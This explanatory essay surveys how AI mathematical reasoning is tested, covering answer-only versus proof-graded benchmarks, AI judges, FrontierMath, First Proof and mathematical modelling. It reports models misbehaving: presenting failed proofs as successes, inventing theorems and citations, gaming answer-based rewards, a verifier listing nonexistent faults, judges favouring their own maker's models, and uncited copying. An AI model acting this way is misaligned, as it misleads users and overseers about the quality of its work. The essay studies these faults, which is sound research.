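Inequalities may be the worst case for answer-only marking. A question can give an inequality problem a numerical answer by asking for the best constant, such as the largest C for which x² + y² + z² ≥ C(xy + yz + zx) always holds. Trying x = y = z shows that C cannot be more than 1, and a solver who knows that the two sides in such problems tend to be equal when the variables are equal will answer 1 straight away. Proving that 1 works requires a separate idea, writing the difference between the two sides as half the sum of (x − y)², (y − z)² and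 (z − x)².

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced IneqMath, a benchmark of inequalities, and scored models on both their answers and their steps. Grok 3 mini fell from 71.5% on answers alone to 6.0% when its steps also had to be sound, and o1 fell from 62.5% to 8.0%. Strict marking of individual steps may exaggerate these drops, but it probably doesn't fully explain them.

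Luong and colleagues, whose 400 answer-only olympiad problems appeared earlier, also built IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems. Half are basic, up to medium IMO difficulty, and half are advanced. Human experts marked each solution out of 7.

| Model | Answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
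| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

The columns use different problems, so the difference between a model's scores in two columns isn't meaningful. Comparing the order of the models in each column is more informative. For example, o4-mini is almost 7 points ahead of o3 on answers but 17 points behind it on basic proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus, however, o3 wrote worse proofs than o4-mini. Small differences between models seem to depend a good deal on the choice of problems and judges.

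Familiar problems can inflate proof scores too. Grok 4 Heavy, a larger version of Grok 4, scored 76.2% on the six advanced problems from the 2025 USAMO but 11.1% on the 18 that IMO medallists had written for the benchmark. Luong and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted, adapting to known problems in ways that did not carry over to new ones.

### How the arguments failed

Mahdavi and colleagues found that invented facts, such as theorems that do not exist, were the most common fault in the proofs of four of the five models they studied. Gemini 2.5 Pro also invented facts at the USAMO, mostly on problems it could not solve. For a problem about sharing cupcakes, it cited a lemma from a paper on fair division that Petrov and colleagues could not find.

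Models often proposed a method without justifying it. Phrases such as "it is easy to show that" tended to replace the hard part of the proof, and o3-mini frequently called crucial steps trivial. Some solutions assumed the conclusion they were meant to prove.

Two other faults were more common on problems with a final answer: generalising from a few examples, as in the disc mistake, and finding a solution by trial and error without explaining why there are no others. Google's Flash-Thinking made the first mistake on a USAMO problem that required a proof about every polynomial of a certain kind. It checked one family of polynomials, with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, and presented this as a proof of the general case.

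Most models calculated well, but the original R1 was an exception. One USAMO problem asks which positive integers k make a certain sum divisible by n + 1 for every n, and the answer is all even k. R1 ruled out k = 4 because it miscalculated the sum for n = 7 as 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8. The correct sum, 3,395,016, is divisible by 8.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their failed attempts as successful. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, only 114 contained an admission of failure, and o3 wrote 109 of those. Anyone using such a model for mathematics had to check every proof, because the model's confidence did not indicate whether the proof was correct.

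### Training on final answers

These habits probably owe a lot to how developers trained reasoning models at the time. In the standard method, reinforcement learning on final answers, the model writes several responses to a question whose answer is known. A program compares each final answer with the key without checking the working, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the correct ones.

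A model trained by rewarding correct final answers gets as much credit for a lucky guess as for a proof, just as it would on a benchmark. Over many thousands of questions, it gets better at whatever produces right answers, including valid reasoning but also guessing from small cases.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit training that rewards correct final answers with taking models from poor scores on the AIME and HMMT to saturation within a year. They also point out that this method rewards flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and that it cannot be used on problems without a final answer.

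The most direct evidence that this training distorts proofs is a solution by Alibaba's QwQ model. On the USAMO problem about k, QwQ correctly gave the answer as all even numbers. It then wrote that the problem "requires a boxed answer", although it didn't, and boxed the number 2. Mahdavi and colleagues conjecture that answer-based rewards also caused the invented facts. Testing this properly would require training two copies of a model that differ only in the reward, which none of these experiments did.

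Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek changed the reward to depend on the proof. They first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier got more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

This created a new loophole, because the verifier could score a bad proof correctly while listing faults that didn't exist. The team therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and made the verifier's reward depend on that judgment too. The second checker's average quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

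The team then used the verifier to train a model that writes a proof and then assesses it. The model's reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a mark for the honesty and accuracy of the assessment. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. A worthless proof receives up to 0.24 if the model admits that it is worthless, and nothing if the model claims it is perfect. Final-answer rewards give no credit for admitting failure.

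For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best of them for up to 16 rounds. Experts then marked the top proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The Putnam problems had been public for months, so the IMO result is more reliable evidence. The method also used a huge amount of computation, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new reward.

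### How far the gap has closed

Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores at the 2025 IMO, only four months after most models had earned almost no points on the USAMO. Both companies used experimental systems, but ordinary models soon got better at writing proofs too.

The 2025 Putnam, held in December, provided an independent check. Its organisers marked six sets of AI solutions in the second round of grading, when they re-mark the best human papers, with the same graders and marking schemes. The graders knew the solutions came from AI but not which system had written each set. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by Dekoninck and colleagues, reports that a DeepSeek model using the procedure from *DeepSeekMath-V2* scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human contestants.

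OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. The MathArena team says the best model available before the 2025 contest scored just below 5%, but this overlooks Gemini 2.5 Pro, which *Proof or Bluff* counts as available and puts at about 25%. Even from 25%, the improvement in one year is remarkable.

For the other models, answer scores were still a poor guide to proof scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on MathArena's answer-only contests (85.8% to 82.3%) but much lower on the USAMO (74.4% to 95.2%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on the answer-only contests and only 47.0% on the USAMO. Newer models have closed much of this gap too, as the full marks at the 2026 IMO suggest.

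Olympiad proofs use only school mathematics, however, and models have done less well on university mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 undergraduate proof problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Many come from subjects that the olympiads leave out, such as probability, differential equations and topology. GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, had the best scores, 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. Claude Opus 4.8 got 59.0% and 40.0%.

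The team discarded problems that models solved consistently, so the remaining ones are harder for models than a typical exam. GPT-5.5's score of about two-thirds therefore doesn't measure how much of what an undergraduate is expected to prove it can prove. An AI system graded the proofs and accepted one only if it passed eight separate checks. On a test set of 94 proofs, this grader accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones.

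If those error rates also applied to GPT-5.5's solutions, the grader would report a score of 0.794v + 0.15(1 − v), where v is the true success rate. The reported 64.5% would then correspond to a true rate of about 77%, and the doctoral score of 48.9% to about 53%. These corrections are rough, because the 94 proofs came from a collection chosen to be difficult to judge. Both corrected scores are still well below GPT-5.5's 98.2% on the USAMO.

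GPT-5.5 also failed differently from the models of 2025. Of its 94 failures in the error analysis, 41 were strategy errors, where the model misread the problem or set out to prove the wrong thing, and 26 were reasoning errors. Reasoning errors were the largest group for Intern-S2-Preview, a much weaker model, at 81 of 177 failures. A strong model that fails now is therefore more likely to have gone wrong at the start, and its later steps may look correct.

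### Why proofs are still hard to mark

Human graders are slow, expensive and not entirely consistent. In the Open Proof Corpus, about a tenth of the proofs had two graders, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each grader was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one grader overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have helped much.

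Using AI models as judges would save money, but early attempts went badly. When Mahdavi and colleagues showed R1 a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, it accepted 48% of the correct ones and 43% of the incorrect ones. o1 accepted more incorrect solutions than correct ones. Petrov and colleagues gave their AI judges a marking scheme and a model solution, but the judges' scores were still far too high. Human graders gave o3-mini's USAMO solutions 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5.

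Later models judge proofs much better. Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges on 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, of which 36% were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would have been right 64% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored below that, at 61.4%, but GPT-5 scored 89.3%, close to the rate at which two human judges agree.

Overall accuracy can hide a judge's bias toward accepting proofs, though. Kong and colleagues gave models 888 proofs that experts had marked, again chosen to be hard to judge. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Such a judge inflates scores and narrows the gaps between models. If half of one model's proofs and a fifth of another's are valid, this judge would accept about 79% and 69%, reducing a 30-point difference to 10 points.

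GPT-5.5 was more balanced, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the invalid ones. When it rejected a valid proof, it was nearly always being too strict, often about conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation. It also sometimes rejected invalid proofs for the wrong reason, and its success rate on them dropped to 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts'.

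A model that writes good proofs is not necessarily a good judge of them. Kong and colleagues tested models on both tasks using the same set of doctoral-level problems. The models that wrote the best proofs tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones, but they were only slightly better judges overall.

AI judges are also biased by which model wrote a proof. On the 2025 USAMO, o4-mini came closer to the human marks than the other AI judges did, but it favoured models from its own maker, OpenAI. It gave o1-pro 12.8 points where the humans gave 1.2, while its 2.0 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was close to the humans' 1.5. In the Open Proof Corpus, three of the four models tested for this were least accurate when judging their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 87.8% of those by Alibaba's Qwen3.

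An AI grader's average scores can be good enough to rank models even when its marks on individual proofs are unreliable. Luong and colleagues built a grader that was given a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Its average scores for 14 models correlated closely with the experts' (0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones), but it sometimes missed high-level errors in logic and sometimes marked down correct solutions for being unconventional. In a separate test, models had to sort 1,000 individual proofs into four grades without reference solutions or guidelines. The best model got 54.0% right, where guessing would get about 25%.

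For the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team tried to reduce these problems by using a panel of three models from different companies as judges. One model first rewrote every solution in a standard style so that presentation would matter less. If the three judges' scores were close, the lowest one counted. Otherwise, the judges saw each other's comments and graded the solution again. The panel's marks were almost identical to the final human marks.

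That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human reviewers could read the panel's explanations while they worked. For the two geometry problems, where solutions ran to pages of algebra, they assumed the panel had found every fault. People had also rewritten most of the AI-drafted marking schemes, whose small flaws in wording had often misled the judges.

Human graders may also be prejudiced about AI. To address this, the organisers of the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer competition gave their jury a set of AI-written solutions without saying where it came from. This works only where human contestants also submit typed solutions, as they do in that competition.

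Some tests avoid judging proofs altogether. MathArena's BrokenArXiv uses false statements, so any claimed proof must be wrong, and its ArXivLean requires formal proofs that a computer can check. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) also relies on a computer, but uses a much simpler formal language whose rules fit into a short prompt. Its problems are pure logic and require no remembered mathematics, so they cover only a small part of what a mathematician does. On these problems, o4-mini, which according to the paper scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, consistently finished in the bottom half of 24 models.

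A program finds the exact step at which each proof fails, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou could also ask the models about that step separately. A model often rejected an invalid inference presented on its own, even though it had made the same inference in its proof.

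## Research-level tests: checked answers and refereed proofs

Models' low scores on the 2025 USAMO reflected both harder problems and the need to write proofs. Tests built from research mathematics help separate the two causes. Some consist of very hard questions graded only on the final answer, while in others referees review complete proofs, as they would for a journal.

### FrontierMath

The best-known answer-only test at this level is FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems cover most major branches of mathematics, including algebraic geometry and category theory, and typically take a specialist hours or days. Gowers looked at a few and thought they were "at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems". None of the six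 models tested at the time solved more than 2% of the problems.

A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it can use up to a million tokens and run its own code while it works. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns none. The model is also asked to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation earns no credit.

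FrontierMath problems ask for large numbers or complicated objects so that the answers are hard to guess. Reviewers check that the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics is below 1%, so a model that guessed on all 338 current problems would, on average, get about three right at most.

This check stops blind guesses but not informed ones. The question about joining points on the edge of a disc would pass it with 100 points, because nobody would guess 3,926,176 by luck. But a solver could still calculate that number without proving anything, by assuming that the table of differences continues in the same way.

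The answer keys were a bigger weakness. In 2024, second reviews of a random sample suggested that about 1 problem in 20 had an error. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Balakin, Bóna and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had contained errors. The hardest level, Tier 4, lost 7 of its 50 problems.

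If a third of the problems really were unusable, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 67%. Such errors are hard to notice in an answer-only test because nobody has to read a model's reasoning when its answer differs from the key.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so comparisons between its models and other companies' models require care.

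### Questions from new papers

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for the test. ArXivMath, one of MathArena's active benchmarks, instead takes its questions from papers that mathematicians have just posted on the arXiv website. Dekoninck and colleagues produce a new edition almost every month and retire it after three months, to limit contamination. Since August 2026 they have used this procedure:

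1. GPT-6 Astra reads the abstracts of new papers and discards about 95% of them.
2. For each remaining paper, it reads the full text and writes one question, with the answer and the passages that support it. It can also reject the paper.
3. The model then checks the question against those passages. The answer has to be unique and new, and the question has to include every definition it needs without giving the answer away.
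4. A person reviews what is left and makes corrections.

One edition requires about $100 in model calls and a day of human work. The team now prefers questions that were open until the paper appeared, and 25 of the 57 questions in August came from papers that resolved an open problem. Models can run Python and other mathematical software, but they can't look up the paper because they have no internet access.

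One August question is about harmonic functions on a ball of radius 1, which are functions whose value at any point inside equals their average over every small sphere around it. It asks how much of the ball's surface can consist of points where such a function and its gradient both vanish, if the function is smooth up to the surface and not zero everywhere. The surface has area 4π, so the answer lies between 0 and 4π, and a guesser would try those two values first. Proving either one would take a construction or an argument that none exists.

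GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model on MathArena, scored 96.5%, 91.5% and 90.4% on the August, September and October editions. On ArXivLean, MathArena's test of formal proofs, it scored 35.8% in September, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 47.2%. The ArXivLean scores would be lower if a reviewer had not first removed statements whose proofs would be too hard to formalise. The gap between the two tests exaggerates the difference between answering and proving, though, because the questions differ and translating an argument into Lean is a separate skill.

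In August, GPT-6.1 Sol presented all its wrong ArXivMath answers as guesses. This is a big improvement over the olympiad models of 2025, which rarely indicated when they had failed, but it doesn't affect the score.

Relying on answers also limits which mathematics a test can cover. Most theorems do not end in a number or a formula, which is presumably one reason so few papers get past the first step. *LemmaBench* (2026) avoids this limit by grading written proofs of lemmas, the smaller results that papers prove on the way to their main theorems.

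### Benchmarks in Leipzig

In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, most of them during a three-day workshop at a Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. Each question needed a unique, hard-to-guess answer other than a proof or a set of necessary or sufficient conditions. At least two of five current models also had to answer the question incorrectly. The questions could not depend on unpublished work, which frustrated many contributors because they would rather have asked about their current research.

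Balakin and colleagues tested the questions in four stages.

| Stage (2026) | Models or settings | Attempts per question | Solved by the best | Unsolved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| May 22 | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| June 2 | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| September 28 | 9 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The number of unsolved questions fell from 41 to 2 in less than three weeks, so the drop mostly reflects more attempts and more computing power, not a new generation of models. GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions with one attempt each and 75 with twenty. In the second stage, a question counts as solved if at least one of the twenty answers matches the key. Only 52% of GPT-5.5's individual attempts matched it, so a researcher without the key would still have to work out which answer to believe.

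Repeated attempts also make a correct guess more likely. The organisers admit that several questions had very few possible answers. If a question has five equally plausible answers, twenty independent guesses will include the right one about 99% of the time.

The September models had web search, and nearly all could run code, which none could in the first stage. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions without a code interpreter and 90 with one, although it also ran at a higher effort setting the second time. The questions had also been public since June. The organisers nevertheless conclude that exercises based on published research no longer challenge the best models much, and the scores support this conclusion.

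One question shows what these answers can hide. It asks for the number of orderings of 1 to k + 2 that have exactly k inversions and in which no four entries, read from left to right, have the relative order 1, 3, 2, 4 or 1, 3, 4, 2. An inversion is a pair of numbers in the wrong order, so 2, 1, 3 has one inversion. The answer must be a generating function, a power series whose coefficients are these counts.

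For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the counts are 1, 2, 4 and 8. As with the disc, doubling then fails, and the next counts are 14, 24 and 40. A solver can get them from a short program and look them up in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The entry gives the generating function as the product of (1 + xⁱ)/(1 − xⁱ) over all i ≥ 1, which is correct. The proof needs several ideas:

1. Call an ordering unbreakable if it cannot be cut into a block of smaller numbers followed by a block of larger ones. An unbreakable ordering of m numbers has at least m − 1 inversions. Here there are k + 2 numbers and only k inversions, so a cut exists. Make the first possible one.
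2. The first block is unbreakable and has larger numbers after it, so no three of its entries can have the relative order 1, 3, 2. The blocks of this kind with j inversions match the ways of writing j as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order.
3. Any number in the first block can play the part of the 1 in a forbidden pattern. Each entry in the second block must therefore be the smallest or the largest of those still to come. Choosing the largest adds as many inversions as there are entries after it, so the second block's inversions form a sum with no repeated terms.
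4. The two sums together make k, and any such pair of sums gives exactly one ordering. Sums of the first kind contribute the factors 1/(1 − xⁱ), and sums without repeats contribute the factors 1 + xⁱ.

At least one model answered this question in May without running any code, so it may well have found a proof. But a model that matched the first few counts to a known sequence would have got the same mark.

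Harder questions sample a wider range of mathematics. Algebraic geometry, which olympiads leave out, comes up in 36 of the Leipzig questions. But the coverage depends on who attended, and the organisers classify only three questions under analysis and one under probability.

### Open problems and verification programs

In July 2026, Epoch AI also launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a test with no answer key. It consists of problems that mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. This works when the solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check.

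In 2019, for example, mathematicians used a huge computer search to find three 17-digit integers whose cubes add up to 42. A verifier only has to cube the integers and add the results, regardless of how they were found. The integers prove that a solution exists, so no written argument is necessary.

A verifier can also accept an answer that leaves the main claim unproved. Suppose a problem asks for a much faster method of factoring large integers. The verifier can run the method on some very large integers and time it. Success would be strong evidence of a breakthrough, but it would not prove that the method works on every integer. Epoch AI allows such problems because they let it ask a much wider range of questions.

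Verifiers cannot usually check that something does not exist. No search can establish that 4 is not a sum of three integer cubes, but a short proof can. Every cube leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and no three of those remainders add up to a number that leaves remainder 4.

Dan Romik, one of the three mathematicians on the project's editorial board, makes the same point in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, noting that a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would have suited the format but a proof would not. Epoch AI expects that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so even a perfect system might be unable to solve them all.

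Formal proofs remove this limitation. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested AI systems on 68 open problems from a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. The systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the other four systems solved none. Bloom chose the 68 from 652 problems for their interest and difficulty, so Astra could probably settle well over 3% of the full set. A system also has to formalise any argument it finds, and Bloom thinks that in many areas this is much harder than finding the argument.

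### First Proof

*First Proof* relies on mathematicians to read the proofs. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, and they kept their proofs encrypted for a short time while anyone could try the questions with AI.

Eight of the ten questions ask whether something exists or is true. If the project had kept the same questions but checked only the answers, someone tossing a coin would have got about four of those eight right.

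The first batch was an informal experiment. The Harvard Math Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some solutions were almost impossible to check, and that it was sometimes unclear how much of the work was done by the AI and how much by the mathematicians coaxing it. The organisers then tightened the rules.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
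| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone | First Proof | First Proof |
| Human help | Not checked | None allowed | None allowed |
| Marking | Online discussion | One verdict per solution, from expert reports | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten new problems. Three of the systems were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times to plan, write and check its work. Two or three experts refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Fixing a gap could count as a minor revision only if a mathematician in the field could obviously do it and nobody would need to check the result.

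For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best system's total at "six or seven", presumably because a technical fault left ProofCouncil, the harness with the most passes, without a solution to one problem. The organisers had already tried the problems on several strong models, and none solved any of them, so the scores are weak evidence of how AI does on easier research questions.

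The referees split between pass and fail on only one of the 39 solutions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces their recommendations. The referees met in person and could ask each other for clarification, which may have helped them agree.

Their reports also describe faults that checking final answers could not reveal. The solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments". Some cited papers for results that those papers did not contain. But one system impressed the referees with a new way of solving a problem about randomly disturbed heat flow, which had taken the mathematicians who contributed it four to five weeks.

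The second problem shows why attribution matters. Richard Schwartz proved, after working on and off for about four years, that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to be twisted into a Möbius band. For First Proof, he restated the problem for surfaces made of stretched and squeezed triangles so that no system could just quote the published theorem. He wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike the published one would be wildly impressive.

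Three systems passed, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof to the new setting. This takes mathematical skill, but several of the solutions also borrowed Schwartz's phrasing, sometimes line by line, and kept the paper's terms and labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human who submitted such work would have faced a plagiarism complaint. The solutions still passed because, under the rules, a correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

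### The third batch

The October batch used ten unpublished results with known proofs of at most 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each system got one attempt per question, and the referees again did not know which system had written which solution. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9 to mark the solutions.

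This batch also introduced penalties for wrong answers. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a system that submitted nothing got 0, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the expected score for submitting a proof with probability p of being right is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Submitting therefore raises the expected score only if the proof is more likely right than wrong, whereas on an answer-only benchmark without penalties, a guess can't lower the score.

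| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Siege, which Anthropic supplied, submitted solutions to five of them, and three were correct. Humanize runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. All its submissions had major errors, so it would probably have scored higher by submitting nothing.

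A harness can help a model or hinder it. ProofCouncil, a harness that used Astra, solved two more problems than Astra did alone, but First Proof (2026) put its cost at $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra. MerLean also used Astra and solved three fewer. The test had only ten problems, with one attempt at each, so a different set could easily have changed these gaps.

The solutions scored worse on writing and citation than on correctness. Reviewers found adequate citations in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's 10. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for exposition, even though 9 of the 10 were correct. Other mathematicians have to follow a proof before they can trust it or build on it, and bad writing makes that much harder.

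GPT-6 Astra also answered 91 of the 100 Leipzig questions in September. If it had a 91% chance of proving each First Proof result, it would prove seven or fewer of the ten only about one time in twenty. The gap is therefore probably not due to chance, but the need to write proofs may not explain all of it, because the First Proof problems may also be harder than the Leipzig questions.

Without referees, totals can be hard to compare even when the researchers are careful. Jiang and colleagues ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the second and third batches and reported nine complete solutions in each. A language model accepted those proofs, and in each batch the team got one of the nine only after lifting the time limit. In another experiment, the agents that proposed intermediate results also reviewed them and rejected only 3 of 831. A new AI reviewer then checked 206 of the accepted results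 and rejected 20.

### What the questions give away

Each First Proof problem, like an olympiad problem, is guaranteed to have a known proof, and that proof is short enough to fit the page limit. In the Möbius problem, the systems had to prove that √3 is the right bound, but they did not have to find the number or come up with the question. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that they test only the last stage of research, and in June they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

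Only one problem in the second batch was solved by all four systems. The problem, from Sucharit Sarkar of UCLA, was to determine whether a newly defined family of shapes can always be shrunk continuously to a point. Before the test, Sarkar had written that the novelty lay in the definition, and that the properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood it.

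## Mathematical modelling

The questions in First Proof, like competition problems, are already stated precisely as mathematics. In mathematical modelling, people turn a real situation into mathematics, solve the resulting problem, and check the result against the situation. Answer-only contests test the solving but very little of the other steps.

### The modelling cycle

Blum (2014), in *Mathematical Modeling*, describes modelling as a cycle of seven steps and illustrates it with a task for ninth-graders. Mr Stein lives in Trier, a German city near the Luxembourg border. Petrol costs €1.10 a litre in Trier and €0.85 across the border. Students have to decide whether it is worth driving to Luxembourg to fill up.

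1. Understand the situation. Mr Stein has to drive there and back, about 40 km in all.
2. Simplify it. Blum looks only at the price of petrol to begin with, and assumes that Mr Stein buys 50 litres and that the car uses 8 litres per 100 km.
3. Turn it into mathematics. Filling up in Trier costs 50 × 1.10. Filling up in Luxembourg costs 50 × 0.85, plus 3.2 × 0.85 for the petrol used on the way.
4. Solve it. The difference is 55.00 − 45.22 = 9.78.
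5. Interpret the result. Mr Stein saves about €10 a tank.
6. Check it. The calculation ignores the time, the pollution and the risk of an accident. If these matter, the modeller goes back to step 2 and revises the model.
7. Write up the answer.

The setter of a contest word problem has usually done the first two steps for the solver, and part of the third. The solver writes down an equation, solves it and perhaps converts the units. The solver does not need to check the model against reality, because the setter guarantees that the data are complete and the answer is unique.

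*Guidelines for Assessment & Instruction in Mathematical Modeling Education* (Bliss, Libertini and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a problem that is closed at both ends. Jim has six pretzels, Suzy has three, and pupils must say how many they have together. The opened-up version asks how many pretzels to pack for a family picnic. Pupils still add whole numbers, but first they have to decide which numbers to add, based on who is coming and what other food there will be.

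School pupils who are used to closed problems often struggle with open ones. One ninth-grader wrote that nobody could tell whether Mr Stein's trip was worthwhile without knowing how much petrol the car used. The pupil had found the right variable but did not assume a value for it. Other pupils ignore the situation and combine whatever numbers they can find. Blum's examples include the question "Henry VIII had six wives. How many did Henry IV have?", which pupils often answer by proportion.

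Skill at modelling may also depend on the mathematics involved. In a German project that Blum describes, pupils' results on modelling tasks using Pythagoras' theorem correlated at only 0.6 with their results on tasks using linear functions. Measurement error must explain some of the shortfall from 1, but one modelling score is probably a poor guide to how someone will do in a different kind of situation.

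### A queue at a till

A contest question might say that a shop's only till can serve an average of 60 customers an hour, and that an average of 50 arrive each hour. It might then ask how long a customer spends on average in the queue and at the till, under the standard single-queue model.

The standard model assumes that customers arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate and that service times follow an exponential distribution. Under this distribution, the time a customer has already spent at the till does not help predict how much longer they will take. Let W be the mean time in hours that a customer spends in the queue and at the till, and L the mean number of people in the queue or at the till.

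A new customer finds L people there on average. Each of them, and then the new customer, takes an average of 1/60 of an hour, so W = (L + 1)/60. When the customer leaves, the people still there are the ones who arrived in the meantime, so L = 50W. Combining the two gives 60W = 50W + 1, and therefore

W = 1/(60 − 50) = 1/10 of an hour, or 6 minutes.

With 58 arrivals an hour, the same formula gives 30 minutes, so 16% more customers make the time five times as long.

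A shop manager would be more likely to ask whether the shop needs a second till. The modeller then has to find out which hour the 50 arrivals refer to. If 50 is an average over the day and 70 people arrive between five and six o'clock, the formula gives an impossible answer of minus 6 minutes. The queue would actually grow by about ten people during that hour.

Even at 58 arrivals an hour the formula can be misleading, because it gives a long-run average that the queue takes days to reach. If the shop opens with no queue, there will be on average fewer than ten people at the till an hour later, compared with the long-run 29. Someone who arrives then can expect to spend less than 11 minutes there, instead of the long-run 30.

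The modeller also has to ask whether arrivals are random. A bus that drops off 15 people at once makes the waits longer than the formula predicts. More regular service makes them shorter. If every customer took exactly one minute, the mean time at 50 arrivals an hour would be 3.5 minutes instead of 6. The mean may also be the wrong thing to calculate. Under the standard model, about one customer in twelve spends more than 15 minutes in the queue and at the till, and those are probably the customers the manager is worried about.

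| Step | Contest question | Manager's question |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | The setter describes one till and one queue | Watch what customers do |
| Simplify and assume | The setter supplies steady rates and random arrivals | Choose the hour that matters and decide whether arrivals are random |
| Build the model | The setter names it | Choose a formula or write a simulation |
| Solve | The solver calculates 1/(60 − 50) | Calculate or run the simulation |
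| Interpret | The solver converts hours to minutes | Weigh shorter waits against the cost of a second till |
| Check and revise | Nothing to do | Time real customers and change the model if it is wrong |

### How people are assessed on modelling

The Consortium for Mathematics and Its Applications (COMAP), an American non-profit, runs two linked contests for undergraduates, the Mathematical Contest in Modeling (MCM) and the Interdisciplinary Contest in Modeling (ICM). Teams of up to three choose one of six problems and have four days to write a report of at most 25 pages. COMAP's *2026 MCM/ICM Results Are In* (2026) describes that year's problems, which included predicting how fast a smartphone battery drains and planning how to get building materials to a Moon colony of 100,000 people.

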